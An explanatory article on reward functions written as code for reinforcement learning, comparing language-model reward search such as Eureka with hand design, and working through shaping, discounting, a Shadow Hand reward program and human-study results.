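# Reward functions written as code: the design space, automated search and human design compared

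## Reward functions as programs, and the designer's problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a software agent learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward. The reward usually comes from a reward function, a short piece of code that scores the current situation. For most of the field's history people have written that code by hand. Since about 2023 researchers have also had language models write and revise it, mostly for simulated robots.

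### A robot hand and a target

In one standard test task, a simulated five-fingered robot hand called the Shadow Hand has to turn the cube it is holding to a target orientation. At every time step the simulator outputs the *state*, here 211 numbers that describe the hand and the cube (strictly an observation, the part of the state that the agent can see). The agent responds with an *action*, 20 numbers that drive the joints. The simulator then computes the next state, and the cycle repeats for a few hundred steps, which make up an episode. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. In this work it is a neural network, and training changes its weights.

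Training aims at a high *return*, the sum of rewards over time with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

*The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual formal model, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now is multiplied by about 0.37, and one 400 steps from now by about 0.02.

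### Sparse and dense rewards

The benchmark counts a success when the hand turns the cube to within 0.1 radians (about six degrees) of the target orientation. After each success the environment picks a new target, and the final score is the number of consecutive successes. One possible reward function uses the same test, returning 1 when the cube is on target and 0 otherwise.

An untrained policy almost never receives the reward of 1. If the cube's orientation and the target were independent and uniformly random, the chance of landing within 0.1 radians would be (0.1 − sin 0.1)/π, about 1 in 19,000, and an untrained hand is more likely to drop the cube than to sample orientations evenly. A learning algorithm works by comparing how well different actions turned out, and when every return is zero there is no difference to learn from. When a success does occur, it follows a long series of joint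 movements, and the reward doesn't indicate which of them mattered. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes this effect in general terms, stating that sparse feedback delays the reward and that the delay slows learning considerably.

A reward like this, which comes only on success or very rarely, is a *sparse* reward. A *dense* reward gives a signal at nearly every step, such as a score that rises as the cube turns towards the target. A wobble that takes the cube from 90 to 80 degrees off target then earns some reward, so the algorithm can reinforce whatever the fingers just did.

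Agents can learn much faster from one reward function than from another, even when the best behaviour is the same under both. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, 2022) recommends rewards with a large "action gap" (the best action stands out clearly from the others) and a short effective horizon (the agent need not look far ahead to identify the best action). It also finds that agents learn faster from a small penalty for every step than from a reward at the goal. Both favour reaching the goal quickly, but only the penalty gives the agent any information before it arrives.

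*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a trade-off between sparse and dense rewards. A success flag is faithful to the task but hard to learn from, while a reward full of helpful hints is easy to learn from but may pull the policy towards collecting hints. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) assumes that a task's own metric is too sparse to learn from, which is true of success metrics like the hand's but not of every metric. For the simulated humanoid that has to run, the benchmark's own score is the distance gained at each step, which is about as dense as a signal can be.

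### The reward design problem

The hand task now has two scores in it, one that the learning algorithm maximises and one that the designer cares about. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made that separation the basis of a formal problem. In the notation that recent papers use, it reads

R\* = arg max over R in 𝓡 of E[ F(A(R)) ]

or in words: among all candidate reward functions, find the one whose trained policy scores best on the designer's own measure. The symbols are:

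- M, the world model: the states, the actions and the transition function, with no reward attached. For the hand, this is the simulator.
- R, a reward function, and 𝓡, the space of reward functions under consideration. M and R together make a complete learning problem.
- A, the learning algorithm with all its settings. It takes R, trains in M, and returns a policy. (Many papers write it with M as a subscript.)
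- F, the *task metric*, which takes a finished policy and returns one number. For the hand, this is the count of consecutive successes. Some papers call it the fitness function.
- E, the average over the luck of training, since two runs on the same R can end in different policies.

R takes a state and an action and returns a number at every step, thousands of times a second in a fast simulator, whereas F takes a whole policy and returns a number once, after training. The designer can only query F, by training a policy and testing it, and cannot work backwards from F to a good R. *A Bird's-Eye View* gives the example of grasping, where the reward might combine how near the gripper is to the object, whether it touches the object and how high the object is, while the designer judges the result by how reliably the trained robot picks things up.

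The formula allows R to equal F, or a one-step version of it. With an ideal learner, that might be the best choice. Real learners have limited time and explore badly, and in 2010 Sorg, Singh and Lewis argued in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-chosen rewards can partly make up for such limits. In a second paper, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, they stated the consequence that a designer can do better by giving a limited agent goals that differ from the designer's own. In the first experiments, which were small, Singh and colleagues gave a simple learning agent a reward that depended on a few features, such as whether the agent was hungry or thirsty. They tried a grid of reward values for every combination of features and kept the reward under which the agent did best by the designer's measure.

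The same reward function can produce different policies if the learning algorithm, or just its settings, changes, so the best reward for a task depends on the learner. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on reusing pieces of reward code, therefore goes too far in claiming that the choice of reward function entirely determines the learned behaviour.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which a language model writes reward code, and one of its training logs shows that F can rise while the average of R barely changes. In that run, on the hand task, R had a single term that rose as the cube approached the target. Between the second checkpoint and the last, F rose from 0.83 to 8.83 consecutive successes, while the average of R stayed between 0.30 and 0.34. A likely reason is that each success brings a new target and the rotation score falls again, so a hand that reaches many targets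 can average about the same R as one that reaches few.

A policy that parked the cube seven degrees off target and held it there forever would collect about 0.98 per step under that reward, roughly three times what the trained policy averaged. Its F would be zero, even though it is the best policy by R. The reward still worked because the learning algorithm, starting from a clumsy hand, reached a different policy. The formula includes A because what matters is the policy that training reaches, which need not be the one that maximises R.

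### Who writes the program

Human-designed rewards are normally code, so it is misleading to describe the newer work as a contest between "rewards as code" and "human-designed rewards". Mathewson (2024) notes in *The Reward Problem* that the reward signal most often comes from a human who explicitly programs a function from the agent's observations and actions to a number.

Robot-learning benchmarks generally come with a hand-written reward for each task, and most papers use this *human baseline* as their standard of human design. Ma and colleagues print a lightly tidied version of one, for a task in which two hands pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The code adds up the distances from the kettle's handle to the five fingertips of the right hand, and does the same for the bucket's handle and the left hand. If both sums are below 0.7, it computes a bonus of 0.5 minus twice the distance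 between the spout and the bucket. The reward is 1 plus the bonus minus the two sums. This code contains variables, terms, a threshold and a weight, as does a language model's version.

*Reward program* here means any reward function written as executable code, whoever wrote it. Human and automated design differ in who writes and revises the program, and by what procedure.

Reward programs differ from reward models, which are neural networks that researchers fit to demonstrations of a task or to people's preferences between behaviours. A reader can edit a single line of a reward program, which is not possible with a learned model.

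### One reward program, term by term

Ma and colleagues print a compact example for the hand task, written by GPT-4. Their figure overlays an early version and its later edits. With the edits in place, the program computes

R = 0.5 · exp(−30·d) + 0.3 · exp(−10·m) − 0.2 · P(ω)

where d measures how far the object is from the target orientation, m is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, and ω is the speed at which the object spins.

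Such a program can be split into structure and parameters. The *structure* is the logic, meaning which variables the program reads, which terms it has, their mathematical form and how they combine. The *parameters* are the numbers, of which there are seven here, counting the two inside P.

**Rotation.** The simulator stores an orientation as a quaternion, four numbers whose squares add up to 1. The program multiplies the object's quaternion with the target's, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Identical quaternions give 1. Subtracting 1, dropping the sign and halving gives d, which for an object at angle θ from the target works out as (1 − cos(θ/2))/2. The exponential then turns this error into a score that is 1 at the target and falls towards 0 away from it. The number 30 is a *temperature*, and it sets how sharply the score falls (in these programs, confusingly for anyone who knows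 the word from physics, a higher temperature means a sharper fall). The early version had 20. The difference is easiest to see in numbers, worked out here from the formula:

| Angle from target | Success signal | Rotation score, temperature 20 | Rotation score, temperature 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180° | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.0000003 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 60° | 0 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 30° | 0 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
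| 5° | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The success column is flat until the very end, which is the sparse-reward problem again. The other two columns slope throughout, but so slightly at 180 degrees that the reward is nearly sparse there too. The higher temperature shifts more of the change in reward from the far side to the last stretch.

A quaternion and its negative describe the same orientation, but the program treats them as opposites. If the simulator reports the negative one for a perfectly placed cube, d is 1, the worst possible value.

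The second term, for distance, is 1 when a fingertip is at the object's centre and falls as the fingertip moves away, to about 0.61 at five centimetres. It rewards the hand for keeping hold of the object. In the early version, as printed, the program added the raw distance to the reward, so fingers further from the object earned more. The revision corrects this by using an exponential that decreases with distance. It then clips the result to between 0 and 1, which has no effect because the exponential is already within that range.

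With these weights, nearly all of the reward early in training is for keeping a fingertip close to the cube. If the cube is 90 degrees from its target orientation and the nearest fingertip is five centimetres from its centre, the rotation term contributes about 0.006 and the distance term about 0.18. Turning the cube starts to count only once the hand can bring it close to the target orientation.

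**Angular velocity.** The revision added the last term, which the code names as a penalty on angular velocity. The penalty P is zero when the angular velocity ω is at most 0.5, and P = exp(−5·(ω − 0.5)) above that. The term is evidently meant to discourage wild spinning, but the minus sign in the exponent makes the penalty largest just above the threshold and almost zero for fast spinning. P is close to 1 at ω = 0.51, about 0.08 at ω = 1, and less than 0.001 at ω = 2.

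Another of Eureka's programs for this task contains the same mistake. The language model took the one-term reward from the training log above and added a spin penalty of identical form, with a threshold of 5 and a temperature of 10, explaining that it would apply to large angular velocities. At ω = 6 that penalty is only about 0.00005, yet the best score rose from 9.29 consecutive successes to 10.43. Each score comes from a single training run, so the gain could be luck. It could also come from the narrow band just above the threshold, where the penalty is large enough to matter. It is very unlikely to come from discouraging fast spins, which was the stated reason for the edit.

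## Why the space of reward programs is large and hard to search

Each of the three terms in GPT-4's program for the Shadow Hand had a flaw at some stage. Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *R\**, argue that reward programs are hard to get right for general reasons. (R\* is the name of their method here, not the optimal reward in the formula above.) Spelled out as premises, the argument runs:

1. The space of possible reward programs is vast.
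2. A program works only if its guiding logic is precise.
3. It also works only if its parameters are precise.
4. To find out whether a program works, the designer has to train a policy on it.
5. Therefore searching the space is inefficient.

Their abstract doesn't state the point about training runs, but the conclusion depends on it, because a vast space is no obstacle when each test takes almost no time. According to *Beyond Scripted Search*, one test takes hours for robot control and power-grid tasks, and a full search takes hundreds of hours.

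### Counting the programs

Suppose a simulator has 12 variables, and a reward program uses three of them, one per term. Each term can take one of four forms: linear, squared, exponential or threshold. There are 220 ways to choose three variables out of 12 and 4³ = 64 ways to assign the forms, so there are 220 × 64 = 14,080 structures. If each program also has six parameters, say a weight and a scale for each term, and each parameter can take ten values, the count grows by a factor of a million, to about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ programs.

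A single machine would need 1.6 million years to try all of these programs at one hour per training run, but less than four hours if each test took a microsecond.

The count omits programs with conditions (the kettle reward adds its bonus only when both hands are close enough), products of terms, and terms that combine several variables. It also counts many equivalent programs more than once because they look different. Even an exact count wouldn't show how hard the search is, because that depends on the share of programs that work. If a share p of proposals works and the designer draws them independently, the chance of at least one success in n training runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and it takes about 3/p runs to bring that chance to 95%. If one proposal in a hundred works, about 300 runs give a 95% chance of success, whether the space holds a thousand programs or ten billion.

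Searches for reward programs use informed guesses rather than uniform random samples. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of Eureka on a task in which a robot arm presses a button. The language model wrote eight programs, all of which ran, and each was used to train a policy for a million simulator steps. The best program's policy succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst program's policy never succeeded. This is only one round on a fairly easy task, but if each guess had a one-in-eight chance of nearly solving a task, 23 independent guesses would give a 95% chance of at least one such program.

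Search seems to work less well on harder tasks. *Beyond Scripted Search* reports that scores levelled off below the maximum in a search of 128 candidates for a task in which two robot hands close a door. Code that fails to run is a smaller problem. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, 16 samples from GPT-4 always included at least one program that ran.

The number of possible programs rules out little besides exhaustive search, which Singh and colleagues could use because their rewards depended on only a few features. The rest of the argument depends on precision, meaning how often a plausible program fails and how much harm a small error does.

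### Errors in the logic

The spin penalty, exp(−5·(ω − 0.5)) above its threshold, looks plausible but has the wrong effect, because it shrinks as the cube spins faster. With its weight of 0.2, it subtracts 0.12 per step from the reward at ω = 0.6 but only about 0.001 at ω = 1.5, so a policy that spins the cube slightly too fast can raise its reward by spinning it faster still. This reading comes from the formula; Ma and colleagues print the program to illustrate the kinds of edit Eureka makes.

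Flipping the sign in the exponent would not fix the term. At ω = 1.5 the penalty would be about 30 per step, while the other two terms together can add at most 0.8, so the policy would learn little except to avoid spinning. A better fix is 1 − exp(−5·(ω − 0.5)), which starts at 0 at the threshold and rises towards 1. It gives 0.39 at ω = 0.6 and 0.99 at ω = 1.5. The example also shows that structure and parameters depend on each other, since a weight of 0.2 is reasonable for the second fix but far too large for the first.

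However, when Eureka added a penalty with the same mistake to another program, the best score went up. Training can evidently work despite some faulty logic, so "precise" overstates what it requires. In the three-term program, the faulty penalty lowers the reward by at most 0.2 per step, within a narrow range of speeds, and the larger terms still encourage the right behavior.

Other errors let the agent collect reward indefinitely. Suppose a gripper receives a reward of 1 for every metre it moves towards a goal and no penalty for moving away. If it starts half a metre from the goal, going straight there earns 0.5. Moving ten centimetres forward and ten back earns 0.1, so five round trips earn as much as reaching the goal, and the gripper can keep repeating them. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 when they rewarded an agent learning to ride a bicycle for progress towards a goal.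 The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

The logic of a reward also includes the choice of variables. If a pouring reward ignores the position of the kettle's spout, no choice of weights can fix it. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) treats the variables that a reward uses, and the operations on them, as a separate search space. Its system keeps a table of how often past candidate rewards used each variable and how often those candidates succeeded.

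### Errors in the numbers

Take a gripper that has to reach a goal. Arrival pays 10 and ends the episode, and every step spent hovering nearby pays w. With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering forever is worth

w + 0.99·w + 0.99²·w + … = w / (1 − 0.99) = 100·w

so hovering beats arriving as soon as w exceeds 0.1. At w = 0.09 the best policy goes straight in. At w = 0.11 it never arrives. A mixed plan, hovering for a while and then going in, is never the best one, because its value lies between 10 and 100·w.

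The threshold also moves with the discount factor. At γ = 0.999 hovering forever is worth 1000·w, and the agent loiters once w exceeds 0.01. A designer who chose w = 0.05 at γ = 0.99 would have a reward that works, and would break it by changing a setting outside the reward program. (A limit on the length of episodes makes hovering worth less and raises the threshold.)

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found real cases of loitering. They used a version of the small grid world in which Singh and colleagues had studied hunger and thirst. Food is in one corner and water in another, the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the designer wants it to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The reward always consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, so the designer chooses only their values.

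One researcher in the study chose a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. When food and water are in adjacent corners, the best policy under this reward does the task. When they are in opposite corners, up to nine steps apart, the best policy under the same reward is to stay by the water, hungry but not thirsty, which fails the task.

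The numbers in a reward program can also leave the best policy unchanged but make it very hard to find, as a high temperature does when it flattens the rotation score far from the target. Suppose a reward includes the term exp(−20·d), where d is the distance to a goal in metres and 20 is the temperature. Moving one centimetre closer raises the term by 0.08 at five centimetres from the goal, but by only 0.00001 at half a metre, which random variation in any other term would swamp. With a temperature of 2, the gain at half a metre is 0.007, about 700 times larger, but the gain at five centimetres drops to 0.018. A designer using a single temperature therefore has to trade guidance far from the goal against precision close to it.

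*Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) provides some evidence that such errors are common in machine-written rewards. It kept the structure of reward programs written by a language model but updated their numbers during training. The resulting policies were better than those trained with the original numbers. Some of that gain may come from varying the numbers during training rather than from correcting them, since the paper compares the updates to a curriculum, in which the learner gets different lessons at different stages.

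### Programs that amount to the same thing

Some changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged, which shrinks the space a designer has to search. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies these changes.

The simplest change that preserves the ranking of policies is to multiply the whole reward by a positive number, which multiplies every return by that number. In a weighted sum of three terms, only the ratios of the weights matter, so the designer can fix one weight at 1. This cuts the 14 billion programs of the earlier count to 1.4 billion. Adding the same constant to every step is also harmless if the task never ends. If success ends the episode, a positive constant can do damage because it rewards the agent for delay, just as the hovering bonus does.

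The more surprising result concerns *shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide learning. Let Φ, the *potential*, be any function that gives each state a number, for instance minus the distance to the goal. For a move from state s to state s′, add the bonus

B(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γ·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γ·Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²·[γ·Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³·Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

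When the discounted bonuses are summed over T steps, every potential except the first and the last cancels, leaving γᵀ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In a task without end, the first term goes to zero as long as the potential stays bounded. If an episode ends in a terminal state, the designer sets that state's potential to zero. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy receives the same extra amount, so the best policy without the bonus is still the best with it.

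Potential-based shaping removes the advantage of moving back and forth. In one example, the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres, γ is 0.99, and a gripper starts half a metre from the goal. Moving ten centimetres closer gives a reward of 0.104, and moving back gives −0.095, or −0.094 after discounting. The round trip totals 0.00995, the same as standing still for two steps.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that the condition is necessary. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other bonus may make a worse policy optimal. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known shaping failures to bonuses that broke the condition, and gave recipes for building potentials from distances and subgoals. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extended the result by describing all the changes that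 preserve the optimal policies. When the environment is known, more changes are safe, such as lowering the reward for an action that was never the best choice.

The Shadow Hand program doesn't have this form because it rewards closeness at every step, as the hovering bonus does. Its best policy is therefore not guaranteed to be the one the designer wants. A designer could get that guarantee by using the program's output as the potential and adding the resulting bonus to a plain reward for success.

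The guarantee covers the best policy but not how soon training finds it. If the potential of each state equals the highest return that any policy can get from there, the best action has an average shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so an agent that looks only one step ahead acts perfectly. Reversing the sign of that potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but the bonus then steers an agent early in training away from it.

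Many learning algorithms store *Q-values*, estimates of the return from taking each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that adding a potential-based bonus produces the same updates as starting the learner with Q-values set from the potential. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at the Q-values, and a bad guess takes time to correct. Since every training run has a limited budget, two programs with the same best policy can still get very different scores on F. Potential-based shaping helps a designer avoid wrong rewards, but the designer still has to search for one that speeds up learning.

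### A good reward for one learner may be a bad one for another

How fast an agent learns from a reward depends on how the agent is trained. Booth and colleagues tested this in their grid world with 5,196 rewards. For each reward, they trained ten agents with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of Q-values. They ranked the rewards by the designer's metric, summed over all of training. Then they changed one setting, repeated the process and compared the two rankings.

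They also wanted to compare Q-learning with three methods that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN), but training a single agent with these methods took between 3 and 11 minutes. At seven minutes each, training ten agents for every reward would have taken about 250 days per method, even in a world of only 36 squares. They therefore used 107 rewards that the participants in their study had written.

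The measure of agreement is Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Learners compared | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
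| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |

A reward's rank with one learner is almost no help in predicting its rank with another. Part of this is probably noise. When many rewards do about equally well, ten agents are too few to rank them reliably, and the correlation falls even if the learners agree. One of the repeat tests supports this. The reward with the largest gap between DDQN and A2C scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. When Booth and colleagues trained 30 more agents with each method, the averages (taken as the midpoints of the printed intervals) were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap shrank by almost half, as one would expect after picking the most extreme of 107 cases.

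The gap was still large and statistically significant, and the pairs they retested for Q-learning, with 1,000 agents each, also held up. So some rewards work with one learner and fail with another. The study doesn't show how common this is outside the grid world. The grid world is also easy enough to need no dense reward. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the task metric itself.

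Each score in a search therefore depends on both the reward program and the learner trained on it. A designer who screens candidates with a fast learner and then uses the winner to train a slower one may have picked the wrong program.

### Why standard optimisers fit badly

Searching for a good reward program means maximising a function that engineers can evaluate but not see inside. They have good methods for this kind of problem, but *Beyond Scripted Search* considers three families of these methods and argues that none applies to reward programs.

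Gradient-based methods must calculate which small changes improve the result. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025) rule them out in *REvolve* because there is no differentiable cost function. A weight in the reward affects the final success rate through many neural network updates and a simulation full of collisions, and the number of successes changes in jumps.

A designer can estimate a gradient by changing each number slightly in turn. For the seven numbers in the Shadow Hand program, that takes eight training runs per step, and each result is noisy because training varies randomly between runs. If the success rate has a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs, the designer needs 32 runs of each version to detect an improvement of 0.05 at two standard errors. Changing the numbers also never adds a missing term or corrects a wrong sign inside a formula.

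*Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) improves rewards with gradients without differentiating F. It trains a generator of parameterised rewards according to how well the resulting policies do on validation tests. The method computes the gradient through the generator's own probabilities and treats the validation score as a plain number, so it still has to sample rewards and train policies on them.

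*Evolution strategies* sample points from a normal distribution, keep the better ones and shift the distribution towards them. This requires a continuous space, and *Beyond Scripted Search* objects that programs are discrete. The objection holds for evolution strategies but not for all evolutionary search. Genetic programming, which mutates and recombines pieces of code, had produced reward functions by 2010, though *A Bird's-Eye View* notes that such flexible program searches needed many evaluations.

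The last family builds a *surrogate*, a fast statistical model that predicts the score of an untested candidate from the scores of tested ones. *Beyond Scripted Search* objects that fitting the model would itself take many training runs. A surrogate also needs a measure of how similar candidates are, and similarity of code can mislead. Two programs can differ by one minus sign and have opposite effects, while two that share no line of code can differ only by a potential-based bonus, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

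The objections to surrogates are much weaker when the reward program's structure is fixed and only its numbers vary. Weights and temperatures are continuous, there are usually fewer than ten of them, and nearby values mostly behave alike (the hovering threshold is an exception). *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied Bayesian optimisation, the best-known surrogate method, to the parameters of reward programs. This converged 35% faster on average on the Isaac Gym robot tasks than leaving the numbers to a language model. Surrogates are therefore useful for tuning a reward program's parameters, even though they fail on its structure.

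Several groups have concluded that structure and parameters are two subproblems that call for different tools. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) argues that systems which optimise both at once end up with poor parameter values and also give too little attention to the choice of terms. The lay summary of *R\** says that naive searches converge slowly and often miss good parameter values, so the method evolves the structure and fits the parameters in separate steps. *A Bird's-Eye View* found diminishing returns from further rounds of search in the methods it compared. Its explanation is that most of the programs are weighted sums and that later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients. If that is right, language-model searches have used full training runs to tune coefficients, which other tools can do with less computation.

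Some of the inefficiency also comes from the search strategy. *Beyond Scripted Search* logged tree searches on seven two-handed tasks and found that 77% of 684 candidates neither beat the best score so far nor appeared in any later prompt. Each of those candidates had a training record showing how every term of the reward had behaved, but the search never gave the language model that record again. The 77% figure alone doesn't prove that the search was bad, because a search that has already found a good program will produce many candidates that fail to beat it.

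## How people design rewards by hand

People who design a reward program by hand also search, usually testing one candidate at a time. They write a first version, train a policy on it and watch its behaviour. Then they change a term or a weight and train again. If a simulated car weaves, for example, the designer might add a penalty on steering. If the car then fails to take corners, the designer might lower the weight of that penalty. They stop when the behaviour looks good enough or they run out of time.

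### What practitioners report

The usual evidence that most people work this way is a survey that Booth and colleagues published with the grid-world experiments described above. They asked 24 practitioners from the AI research divisions of two large companies and from two US universities about the reward function they had designed most recently. Half had last worked on a robotics task, and 22 (92%) had refined their reward by trial and error. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 98%, which supports "most" but not a much stronger claim.

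Fifteen respondents started from a reward someone else had written. To judge a candidate reward, 18 watched the trained agent, 15 plotted a performance metric, and only two scored example episodes.

Ma and colleagues quote the 92% and add that 89% of respondents called their own rewards sub-optimal, but the second figure probably counts ticks instead of people. The nearest question asked whether respondents had seen suboptimal behaviour after training, and they could tick several answers. Of the 35 ticks, 31 (89%) were for some version of yes. Four of the 24 respondents said no, so at most 20 (83%) said yes. Eleven of the 31 ticks came from people who had responded to the behaviour by changing the learning algorithm or its settings, so the ticks don't all indicate a bad reward.

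*Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites the same survey for the claim that over 90% of practitioners devote substantial effort to adjusting rewards, but Booth and colleagues asked about trial and error, not effort.

### Thirty people and four numbers

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design a reward for the grid world with food and water, where a reward consists of four numbers. They called the participants experts, but to qualify, people needed only research experience with reinforcement learning or a course that covered it in depth. Seventeen were PhD students and seven were undergraduates.

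Each session lasted an hour. Participants chose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings, and trained at least three agents. After each run they could see the task metric, the return under their own reward and a map of where the agent had spent its time. At the end they submitted their best combination, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents.

Although agents can learn this task from the task metric alone, all but one participant added hints. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

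To test the submitted rewards, Booth and colleagues used a planning algorithm to compute the best policy under each one, so randomness in training could not affect the results. They called a reward valid if this policy did the task as well as the best policy under the task metric. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 were, so 53% of the participants had submitted a reward that fails in at least one layout. The first 12 participants struggled with a 6×6 grid. The other 18 got a 4×4 grid, and 8 of them still submitted an invalid reward.

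One of the invalid rewards came from a participant who ranked the four states from best to worst. The participant assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 to being both. They considered thirst worse than hunger, so they assigned 0.3 to being only hungry and −0.35 to being only thirsty.

The ranking looks sensible until one adds up the rewards. An agent that isn't thirsty becomes thirsty with a probability of 10% at each step, and in the worst layout of the small grid the food is nine steps from the water. Suppose the agent walks to the food, eats, and turns back as soon as it gets thirsty. By a rough calculation, an average trip has 5.5 steps of being only hungry, 3.5 steps of being neither, and 6 steps of walking back hungry and thirsty:

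5.5 × 0.3 + 3.5 × 1 − 6 × 1 ≈ −0.9

Fifteen steps of standing at the water and drinking earn up to 4.5. The best policy therefore never goes to eat.

Most participants (83%) judged how good each state is on its own. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards, because a learning algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time. Only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. One of them explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet submitted a reward with that fault (the one with two values of 0.5 in the previous section).

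### Fitting a reward to one learner

In the same study, Booth and colleagues tested whether people overfit their rewards to one learning algorithm. They trained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C at standard settings, ten times each. They scored the agents by the number of steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes of 200 steps. They counted a participant as having overfitted if a discarded reward beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 steps, or an average of four per episode, with any of the three algorithms.

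Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted by this count. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN (about 28 steps without hunger per episode) and submitted one that scored 1,031 (0.2 steps).

The criterion is easy to meet. A typical participant had about three discarded rewards, each tested with three algorithms, which gave about nine chances to meet it, and averages over ten runs are noisy. The test also ignored the participant's choice of algorithm and settings, although the task was to find the best combination of reward, algorithm and settings.

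Overfitting in this sense isn't obviously a mistake, either. In the reward design problem stated earlier, the learning algorithm A is fixed, so a good designer should fit R to it. This becomes a problem when someone reuses the reward with a different learner or uses it to compare two learners.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) object to trial and error on more basic grounds. They regard the reward as the specification of the problem, which shouldn't change to suit a candidate solution. They make exceptions for shaping rewards that the designer keeps separate from the true reward, and for cases where watching the agent changes the designer's mind about what the task is. Booth and colleagues similarly advise writing two functions, one that defines the task and another that helps the agent learn. A benchmark with its own task metric already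 has this separation, but driving has no agreed metric, so its reward often has to serve both purposes.

### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, 13 of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They picked ten for close study and wrote to the authors for missing details. They then applied eight checks to the papers' reward functions. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a problem, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

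| Check | What a failure looks like | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a style of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 papers clearly use shaping; none of the 8 studied closely discusses whether it is safe |
| Preference order | A drive that people think worse gets the higher return | 7 of 9 rewards put a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Driving beats parking even at an unacceptable crash rate | All 9 rewards |
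| Loopholes | The trained policy behaves badly because the reward pays for it | One mild case, a racing car that stays in the middle of the track |
| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something that matters, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Redundant outcomes | Two terms count the same damage twice | No count |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to make the agent perform better | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
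| Incomplete description | The paper omits the discount factor, the rules for ending an episode or the like | 9 of 10 papers |

The preference check needs only arithmetic. The paper that introduced CARLA, an open driving simulator, used this reward at each step:

r = Δd + 0.05·Δv − 0.00002·Δc − 2·Δs − 2·Δo

Here Δd is the progress along the route in metres and Δv the change in speed in km/h. Δc is the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. Δs and Δo are the changes in how much of the car is on the pavement or in the other lane. Knox and colleagues compare three outcomes for a trip of one kilometre:

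- The car arrives safely at 60 km/h. It earns 1000 for distance and 3 for speed, so the return is 1003.
- It stays parked, and the return is 0.
- It drives halfway, swerves into the other lane and is a total wreck. It earns 500 for distance and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for the lane and 0.00002 for the damage. The return is 501.

Driving into a certain crash therefore beats staying parked by 501. The damage costs as much as the car earns by moving forward a fiftieth of a millimetre. (A weight that small suggests that whoever chose it had a much larger unit of damage in mind.)

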